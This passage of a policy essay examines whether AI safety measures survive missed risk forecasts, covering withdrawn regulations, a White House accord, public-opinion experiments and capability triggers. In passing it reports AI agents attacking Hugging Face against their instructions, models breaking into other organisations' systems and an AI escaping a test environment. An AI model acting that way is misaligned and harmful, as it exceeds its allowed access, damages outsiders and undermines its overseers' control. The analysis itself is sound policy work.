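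Failed prophecies matter less to Hyden's argument than the article's title suggests. His main target is Senator Sanders's bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. He opposes it because he thinks it would hurt the economy, delay new medicines and hand the lead to China. None of these objections depends on past predictions having failed. He wants companies' precautions to stay voluntary but doesn't ask companies to drop them.

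Some advocates of AI safety also think that earlier alarm damaged their credibility. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "some of the least sensible voices" had dominated in 2023 and 2024, that they had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and that "a backlash was inevitable". This is his impression, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in distancing himself from people who wanted to stop AI companies. If he is right, overstated warnings reduced public support well before any forecast date had passed.

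### Measures withdrawn, delayed or rewritten

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President J. D. Vance sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", in the words of Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. The government's AI Safety Institute survived, but the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

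Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and report serious incidents. OpenAI had argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and Newsom had worried publicly about a chilling effect on open-source developers. In his veto message, he instead wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers.

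The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or loan applications, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment that made both changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start, The National Law Review reported. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the cost of compliance.

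Companies have rewritten their own rules too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that competitor. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying usage rules were a better way to deal with it.

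Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train models above a given capability level without matching safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop unilaterally and replaced it with regular risk reports, goals for its safety work and recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that with AI advancing so rapidly, unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

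| Measure | What happened | Reason given at the time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | Revoked January 2025 | Hindered innovation, served the other side's politics | Change of government |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Covered only the largest models; opponents cited innovation | Competition and cost, with an objection to the design |
| California's election deepfake laws | Struck down August 2025 | Free speech and platforms' legal immunity | Legal challenge |
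| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Standards not ready, compliance too expensive | Cost or unreadiness |
| OpenAI's framework | Loosened April 2025 | Rivals might release without safeguards | Competition |
| Anthropic's policy | Promise to stop alone dropped February 2026 | Rivals would carry on | Competition |

Nobody gave a missed forecast as the main reason for any of these changes. Stated reasons can be misleading, since a politician who thinks "nothing bad has happened yet" may prefer to talk about innovation, but the timing is more reliable evidence. In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order, about five weeks after Biden signed it and before any forecast behind it could have failed. The EU's high-risk duties address discrimination and other harms that AI can do today, so they never depended on a forecast of when superintelligence would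 arrive.

OpenAI's decision on persuasion is the most likely case of a developer weakening a safety measure because a forecast failed, without saying so. The decision came five months after an American election that persuasive AI had not disrupted. OpenAI did not mention the election, and it kept its restrictions on using its models for political campaigning.

Anthropic's change suggests that a voluntary safety measure can also weaken when a forecast comes true on time. A promise to stop training is easy to keep while the capability that triggers it is years away, but becomes much harder to keep once competitors are close to the same capability. Kaplan cited the speed of AI progress as a reason for giving up the promise.

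In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, argues that the people warning of superintelligence are sincere but wrong, and that company leaders will abandon any promise once it becomes inconvenient. The last two rows of the table support the claim about company leaders. However, OpenAI has since tightened its rules again. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it described new requirements for safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and for a review before a model moves from research to use by staff or the public.

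### From "hoax" to accord

On 14 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He called warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy", and told a technology conference by phone that fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season.

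People can accuse those who warn about AI of bad faith as soon as a warning appears, without waiting for a forecast to miss its date. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the version of this charge that blames the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He adds that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are correct, since independent experts can share a mistake.

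Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use,
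- an internal team that checks whether those controls work,
- an outside auditor or evaluator,
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The accord created no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks treated the accord as the end of the matter, while Amodei called it only "a start".

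The pledges also had no deadlines at first. The White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and wait years for a report.

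The change of direction from "hoax" to accord in two weeks was smaller than it looks. Trump had also said in September that "we have to be a little careful", and a voluntary federal framework for reviewing the most advanced models already existed under an executive order of 2 June. Five days before the "hoax" posts, advocacy groups complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework was secret. The administration has consistently preferred voluntary arrangements to binding rules, but in the autumn it began publicly asking the companies for specific precautions.

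Anthropic then went further than the accord required. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to safety projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

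Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone, but nine months later it slowed down without other companies doing the same. Karpf's rule that companies will never restrain themselves is therefore too strong, although the six-week delay may not add much safety. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

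### Incidents and forecasts in the autumn measures

Safety incidents were a major reason for the accord. Basu presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. One clause asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this clause to disclosures by three of the signatories. One of the three, Anthropic, had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission.

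Incidents alone may not have produced the accord. Companies had been disclosing them since the summer, but the accord came only after Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay had put extinction and self-improving AI in the headlines. All of this happened within about ten weeks, so nobody can use the timing to separate the influence of the incidents from that of the forecasts. Even if the forecasts helped produce the accord, the case for its terms does not depend on them. Someone who expected no AI takeover this century could still want outside auditors for software that breaks into strangers' computers.

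In his September plan, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the acceleration since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He conceded that the attack is easy to dismiss because it did little damage, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could do far more. He wrote that in six to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

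The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents can behave this way, while the forecast concerns how soon they will be capable enough for such behavior to be disastrous. If humans still control the internet in September 2027, the case for slowing down will be weaker, but the attack will still be evidence of how agents can behave. Amodei's call to limit the pace of progress would then lose more of its justification than his first step, which is to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.

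Anthropic's delay depends most on expectations. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted it. The company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training the next generation. That is a judgement about what the next model may be able to do and who may try to steal it. The judgement isn't tied to a particular year, and the delay is so short that it will probably end before any forecast in this report can fail.

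Measures based on incidents weaken as people forget the incidents. If there are no new break-ins in 2027, auditors and evaluators will look less necessary, whether or not the forecasts come true.

### How few dates have come due

Of the six measures in the table, only California's election laws were clearly still undecided when the date of the forecast behind them passed, and the lawsuit that ended them began before that date. One case is far too few to show that missed dates are harmless. Even if a missed date destroyed half of all the measures that depended on it, there would be an even chance that a single case showed no damage from the missed date.

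The forecasts whose dates have passed also did not lead to large sacrifices. No company stopped work because of election deepfakes, and filters against biological requests were a small burden on Anthropic and OpenAI compared with a pause. The public had no reason to feel that it had given up anything large for nothing. If a takeover forecast led to an expensive pause and its date passed without a takeover, the public's experience would be closer to that of the swine flu vaccinations than to anything in AI policy so far.

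Larger tests of the forecasts will come in 2027. Amodei's warning about a botnet covers March to September of that year, and Coxon's warning about things being out of control covers the end of it. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei also predicted in January 2026 that AI would be as capable as all humans within two years. Fortune judged his earlier forecasts of capabilities largely accurate and those about AI's effects less so. If that pattern continues, the capabilities may arrive roughly on time without the predicted harm, and the two sides will disagree about whether anyone was wrong.

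The new Congress that takes office in January 2027 will also make the results hard to interpret. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions on AI development are growing as the balance of power shifts. A change of government ended Biden's order, but this one could produce the first binding federal limits on advanced AI. Any limits Congress passed in 2027 because of this autumn's warnings would be less than a year old when Coxon's date arrived.

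## Reasons for a safeguard that do not depend on a date

Legislators who limit AI in 2027 because of warnings from the previous autumn may soon need another reason to keep the limits. Supporters of AI safety measures often make four arguments that do not name a year: even a small chance of disaster is worth insuring against, AI systems already do dangerous things, the measure is useful for other purposes, and institutions take years to build. A missed date affects each argument differently.

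### Insurance against an unlikely disaster

People keep their fire insurance after a year without a fire, and they don't accuse the insurer of raising a false alarm. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, makes a similar case for AI, in line with the cost-loss rule. It criticises the argument in a 2023 *Nature* editorial that people should stop talking about AI doomsday because AI already poses other risks.

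The case for a safeguard can still hold after its supporters admit that a forecast was too early. In a comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a supporter of effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety research, agreed that its members expect AGI too soon and will lose some credibility. The commenter still thought that a 10% chance of current methods leading to AGI was "more than enough" to justify their work. Most of that work is inexpensive research into whether the danger is real and what to do about it, whereas the same 10% chance might not justify a pause in AI development.

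A missed date weakens the insurance argument by lowering the probability of disaster, and how much this matters depends on the measure. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who that November gave a chance of "maybe 20%" that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Suppose a legislator gives equal weight to a risk of 20% a year and a sceptic's 1%, and so starts with the average, 10.5%. By the method used earlier for the official and the two hypotheses, the chance for the coming year falls to 9.5% after one year without a disaster, 5.9% after five and 2.4% after 12.

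Now compare two measures against a loss of 20. A pause costs 1 a year and prevents half the loss, because some foreign developers carry on. A reporting law costs 0.1 a year and prevents a fifth of the loss. Their thresholds are:

pause: 1 / (0.5 × 20) = 10%

reporting law: 0.1 / (0.2 × 20) = 2.5%

The legislator should support the pause at first and drop it after a single quiet year, but the reporting law remains worth having until 12 quiet years have passed. The law stays worthwhile for longer partly because it costs little and partly because it prevents a fifth of the loss. If it prevented only a twentieth, its threshold would be 10%, the same as the pause's, and it would fail the test as soon as the pause did. Supporters who rely on the insurance argument therefore have to show that a cheap measure works.

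### Incidents and measured abilities

Arguments from present evidence keep their force after a forecast's date passes, and they may persuade people whom forecasts do not. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Liberals found the first script, which cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

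Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that, for the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible scaremongering. The firm calls the effect sizable but gives no figures, and it had also changed other parts of the script, so the account of the attack may not explain the whole effect. The firm was also looking for a message that would win support for regulation.

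In the first round of the same research, participants supported six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This result matters more for durability. If the same is true of voters in general, a failed forecast of catastrophe would not undermine many supporters' reasons for backing these policies.

Some safeguards are based on a model's measured abilities. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to a vetted group of defenders, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. The company needed no forecast to justify this restriction, but its reason can still expire. The restriction protects very little once defenders have repaired the software or anyone can download an equally capable model.

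Present evidence also supports some measures much better than others. An AI's escape from a test environment is a good reason to improve test environments, but it is a reason to ban superintelligence only for someone who thinks today's failures are small-scale examples of what much more capable systems might do. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes a disagreement about whether that extrapolation is warranted. Someone who accepts it is still relying on a forecast, though perhaps one without a date.

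### Agreement without shared reasons

A company that protects its models from theft hinders ordinary criminals, foreign intelligence services and anyone who might use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. People who worry about any one of these threats can support the same security rule without first settling their disagreements about superintelligence.

Stix and Maas call this an *incompletely theorized agreement*, a term from constitutional law for cases where people agree on what to do but disagree about why. They recommend it when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their precedents. They hoped to unite researchers working on present harms, such as biased algorithms, with those worried about advanced AI. For example, both groups could support rules against AI-generated disinformation, the first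 to protect public debate now and the second because a misinformed society would handle later dangers badly.

They expected rules of this kind to have "a longer shelf-life", because the rules would not assume that AI will advance and would not become obsolete if it did. A joint essay of November 2025 provides a small test. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did, wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another co-author of *AI 2027*. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, all five agreed that:

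- developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe,
- independent auditors should examine AI systems during training and at the end of it,
- whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need stronger protection,
- governments need enough expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models,
- nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

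They wanted laws that people could support "regardless of the particular AI timeline". All five thought that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues had moved their estimates earlier, and the case for every policy on the list was at least as good as before. If the estimates had instead moved ten years later, Kapoor and Narayanan's reasons would not have changed, because the two of them favoured these policies without expecting AGI soon.

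The list does not include a pause in AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan think that obstacles outside the laboratory will slow AI down anyway, so they have much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a pause. People with such different views will usually agree on moderate measures, which will seem inadequate to those who think only a drastic measure would prevent a takeover.

A safeguard can be much more likely to last if several reasons support it. Suppose a reporting law has three arguments behind it, any one of which is enough to keep it, and each has a 40% chance of failing within ten years. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6%. In practice the failures are probably linked, which would make that chance higher, since Breznitz found that a false alarm also lowers trust in similar warnings.

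Relying on a single reason for a safeguard is risky because experts disagree about which AI dangers are most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three types of AI risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice but appeared on only 26.8% of lists, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of lists. A law that addressed only one of these dangers would miss all three of the top concerns of at least 73% of the experts.

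Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle. Because the parties never discuss their reasons, they may not know when they will start to disagree. Two groups might both vote for outside audits, then quarrel over whether the auditors should spend their time on biased hiring software or on models that deceive their testers. A missed forecast could start that quarrel sooner by giving one side a new argument for moving the auditors to other work. The law would still require audits, but the auditors might stop checking for dangerous capabilities.

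Vague agreements are worse still. Stix and Maas warn that if everyone endorses "responsible AI development" and nobody specifies a test, the parties will hide their disagreement without gaining a policy. Salvaggio (2025) is harsher in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, arguing that words like "safety" and "responsibility" let people with incompatible views work together only by leaving out politics, including the power of AI companies. He also says that this shared vocabulary comes from people who consider AGI inevitable, and that it encourages officials to trust unreliable systems.

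Salvaggio wrote in October 2025 that the evidence of progress towards AGI was flimsy. Events since then have weakened that judgement, but his point about vocabulary does not depend on it. A sceptic who helps pass an "AGI safety act" has accepted a name that opponents can ridicule if AGI does not come. The same rules would be harder to ridicule under the name "AI incident reporting act".

### Time to build institutions

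Hiring inspectors, writing standards and learning to test new models can take years. According to the lead-time argument, governments should therefore start before they know when dangerous AI will arrive, and if it arrives late, they will have gained time to prepare. Even Marcus, a prominent critic of short forecasts, accepts part of this. He wrote in 2026 that society should work much harder on AI safety because "even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot".

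A missed forecast can strengthen the case for a safeguard that takes years to build. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in either two years or six, with equal probability, and an inspectorate takes five years to build. A government that starts now has a 50% chance of finishing in time. If two years pass without dangerous AI, only the later date remains possible, so that chance rises to 100%. A government that cancelled the inspectorate then would lose a safeguard that was certain to be ready in time. One that waited those two years before starting would finish in year seven, a year too late.

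The possible arrival dates span a much wider range than the labels "short" and "long" timelines suggest, and Forethought's *Broad Timelines* treats the choice between the two as too narrow a basis for plans. One reader argued in reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that most people should still concentrate on an early arrival, because fewer people are working on the problem now, less will have changed by then, and a fast arrival would be more dangerous. That may be good advice for an individual researcher, but if everyone followed it, nobody would start the projects that take five years, and governments would be almost as unprepared for a late arrival as for an early one.

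*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, tries to plan for five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a "takeoff" in which AI systems automate their own improvement. CFG's evaluators rated more than 40 policies and kept 20 that they thought would do well in all five. Several would make AI safer, such as hiring experts into government at close to industry pay, funding safety research, and developing ways to verify that countries are keeping an AI agreement. CFG argues that governments could not build such capacity quickly enough if a takeoff came, so it "must already be in place".

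These ratings are the evaluators' opinions. A policy that suits every future is also not necessarily a safety measure. For example, CFG's list also includes special zones where companies can build AI data centres with fewer delays. These zones may be good for Europe's economy in all five futures, but they could also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

One objection to the lead-time argument is that an inspectorate designed for today's models may be useless for those of 2040, and money spent on it now will be unavailable later. Stix and Maas mention people who would rather wait for this reason, but consider the view uncommon and think it exaggerates the problem. The risk of waste depends largely on what the government builds. A set of test questions may be out of date within months, but staff who know how to design tests should stay useful for much longer. The AI Futures Project's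 *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea that governments should prepare only for sufficiently immediate risks.

This argument does little to support a pause, since companies can stop training much faster than a government can build an institution. Lead time is a reason to prepare the means of enforcing a pause, such as equipment that detects secret training, and to leave the pause itself for later. The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US disagrees. *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) argues that a strong proposal should not depend on every change in the forecasts, and gives an indefinite pause as an example of a robust one. But a pause that begins 15 years too early delays medicines and other benefits by 15 years more than one that begins just in time. Only someone who thinks the danger could arrive at almost any moment can ignore that difference.

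### Whether to name a date at all

If these four arguments can support a safeguard without a dated forecast, advocates might do better to stop publishing dates. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that such forecasts have already done serious harm. He says that people who wanted to slow AI down proclaimed that language models would soon transform the world, which gave free publicity to the companies building AI and helped convince the White House that the models were essential to national survival.

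Marcus's example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. By his account, Amodei would not let the government use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control, and Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract full of loopholes. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because of hype the forecasters had made worse. He also thinks dramatic predictions distract from cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and may produce a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI arrives.

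Marcus offers the link to Hegseth only as a possibility, and it is hard to test. A defence secretary can want a useful technology without believing that superintelligence is near, and investors can see for themselves that AI companies' revenue is growing. The same essay quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". That does not fit the record on capabilities, where most forecasters, including many alarmed ones, underestimated progress.

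Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe. In one experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this result was borderline and did not recur in the larger experiment that followed.

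*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the distraction argument step by step. However, legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, even if individuals can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund and regulate.

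The accusation that AI safety researchers have already cried wolf is weaker, because the people who make it often count statements that were not dated warnings. Jones, for example, lists Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse and Musk's talk of putting a man on Mars. These were optimistic promises about products, and none came from an AI safety researcher. In the best-known warning of 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They gave no date.

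Asking for strict rules on a certain kind of model is not a prediction that the model will cause a catastrophe, just as requiring smoke alarms in every house is not a prediction that every house will burn. Critics also treat calls for regulation as failed predictions, however, and badly chosen rules can make advocates look alarmist. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed demanding requirements for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU's later threshold for systemic risk. Companies had already released models above that level, and no catastrophe followed.

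Some people in the effective altruism movement doubt that missed dates would damage reputations for long. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have warned of war since the 1960s and still get a hearing, as do climate activists whose worst predictions have not come true. AI will probably keep improving visibly, so a forecast that fails in 2029 may look premature rather than absurd. Others in the movement expect lasting damage, because if AI brings large benefits and no catastrophe, the public may conclude that the danger was imaginary just as the systems become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The historical examples do not settle this, because people forget the movements that lost their audience.

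Advocates of naming dates say that politicians do not act urgently on a danger that might arrive at any time. They also appeal to honesty. The post *Consider chilling out in 2028* urged worried readers to re-evaluate if the world still looks much the same that year. In a discussion of the post, someone asked whether the *AI 2027* team had chosen an early date to frighten people. A co-author replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." Hiding the estimate to protect the team's reputation would have misled readers about what the forecasters believed and withheld the yearly probability that officials need to decide on a costly measure such as a pause.

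Adding qualifications creates another problem. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris and the AI Futures Project obscure the possibility of mass death with dry caveats, and that Hubinger mentioned it as casually as a fun fact. He adds that protesters' posters saying AI will kill us all are at least clear. But the posters leave out the probability, and in the laboratory, people made better decisions when given a probability than when given only a recommendation.

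Forecasters can avoid much of the conflict by publishing their forecast with its probability and range, and by letting each safeguard be justified by the arguments that actually support it. Sponsors of a security law would then cite thefts and break-ins, and mention the forecast as a reason to hurry. Sponsors of a pause could not honestly do the same, because their case depends mostly on the forecast.

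### How dates and purposes affect public support

Urgent dates may not help get measures adopted, since they may not increase public support for government action. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the shorter timelines did not generally increase support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

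Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Advocates may therefore gain less public support from an alarming date than they expect. However, the experiment concerned jobs, and a single short text may have little effect on policy views whatever date it contains. Naming a date could also influence officials and company managers more than it does the public.

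A measure's stated purpose seems to matter more. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report surveying 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, who chose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules. They randomly varied whether each rule aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether it was national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule if it aimed at safety, about four times the effect of either other feature. This preference was clear in six countries but fell just short of statistical significance in China.

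Lundgren and Tallberg's survey did not mention dates, and the aim of safety was still popular. It was most popular among people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable. Support might therefore fall if a missed date made AI seem less risky, but the survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether anyone would change their mind.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger oversight, asked 1,007 likely American voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, even though the ban would have lasted only until research proved such systems safe. But 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which would amount to much the same ban. People tend to agree with statements that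 sound sensible, so the choice between two policies probably better predicts how they would react to a costly measure.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. An advocate who leads with extinction is thus using the least popular theme, which is also the one most exposed to a missed date. But a campaign about children may produce a law on chatbots for teenagers, which would not stop someone stealing a model or keep an AI agent inside its test environment.

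Good news about AI can reduce support for regulation too. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which people who read about AI's environmental benefits became less supportive of regulation. Several years of useful AI products might have a similar effect whether or not any forecast failed, which would make it hard to tell how much of a decline in support was due to a missed date.

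Participants in these experiments were not told that an earlier forecast had failed, so the results don't show how a missed date affects support for a safeguard. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by showing everyone the same proposed law and telling a random half that its supporters had wrongly predicted a disaster. The study would also vary whether the law's stated purpose was to prevent that disaster or to deal with break-ins that had already happened. Menon and Zhang could also interview their participants again in 2027, because one group read a forecast for 2026 and that year is almost over.

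## Triggers, reviews and expiry dates

Whether a law survives a missed forecast depends partly on whether it has an expiry date. Supporters of a law that expires at the end of 2029 must win a vote to keep it, while opponents of an otherwise identical law with no end date must win a vote to repeal it. Most repeal campaigns fail, so the law with no end date is much more likely to last, whether or not it should. Drafters can also write a law that applies once AI systems reach a stated ability, rather than using dates.

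### How a capability trigger works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have certain safeguards ready if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons, and it has five parts:

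1. Someone names the ability, in this case coaching a person with no expertise through making a weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale.
2. Testers look for it. Ideally they would give novices the model and compare them with novices who lack it, using a harmless stand-in for the weapon, much as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. Most testers use quizzes instead. A quiz is easier than the real task, so a model that fails it probably lacks the ability, but a pass proves little.
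3. The commitment sets a threshold. Karnofsky suggests a chance of success above about 10% for someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months.
4. Above the threshold, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably refuses such help, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do this should not even keep the model.
5. Someone has the power to enforce all this. At first that may be only the company's board and outside auditors, but Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to fail in the long run without regulation.

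People who disagree about timing can agree on a commitment like this. Those who expect the ability next year expect strict safeguards then, while those who think it will never arrive see the company agreeing to little more than regular testing. If a forecast date passes and no model has the ability, the commitment continues by default and requires little beyond that testing.

A trigger works only if somebody pays for the tests. If a missed forecast led a legislature to close its testing laboratory, the trigger would remain law but never go off. Triggers also work badly for harms that build up through many small incidents, because there is no single ability to test for. Karnofsky (2024) proposed only six candidate abilities in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*.

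### A company's trigger and a law's trigger

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the EU's AI Act has one for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Both thresholds contain Karnofsky's five parts.

| Part | Anthropic's research threshold | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Matching or exceeding the most advanced general-purpose models |
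| Test | Anthropic's own measurements and forecasts | Computing power used in training, though the Commission can use other evidence |
| Threshold | Two years of normal progress in one year | 10²⁵ operations |
| Safeguard | Work towards the company's published safety goals | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| Enforcer | Anthropic, with some outside review | European Commission, which can fine the developer |

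Under the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model is not dangerous despite the computing power used to train it.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met its research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The previous day it had said that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Counting expected doublings makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waited for proof would act too late.

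However, a trigger based on an expectation is still partly a forecast. In its filing, Anthropic did not give a date, name the models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected. Without a date, the forecast cannot be late, but outsiders also have no way to tell when it has failed, as with the forecast that the Tokai earthquake could come "at any time".

### How triggers fail

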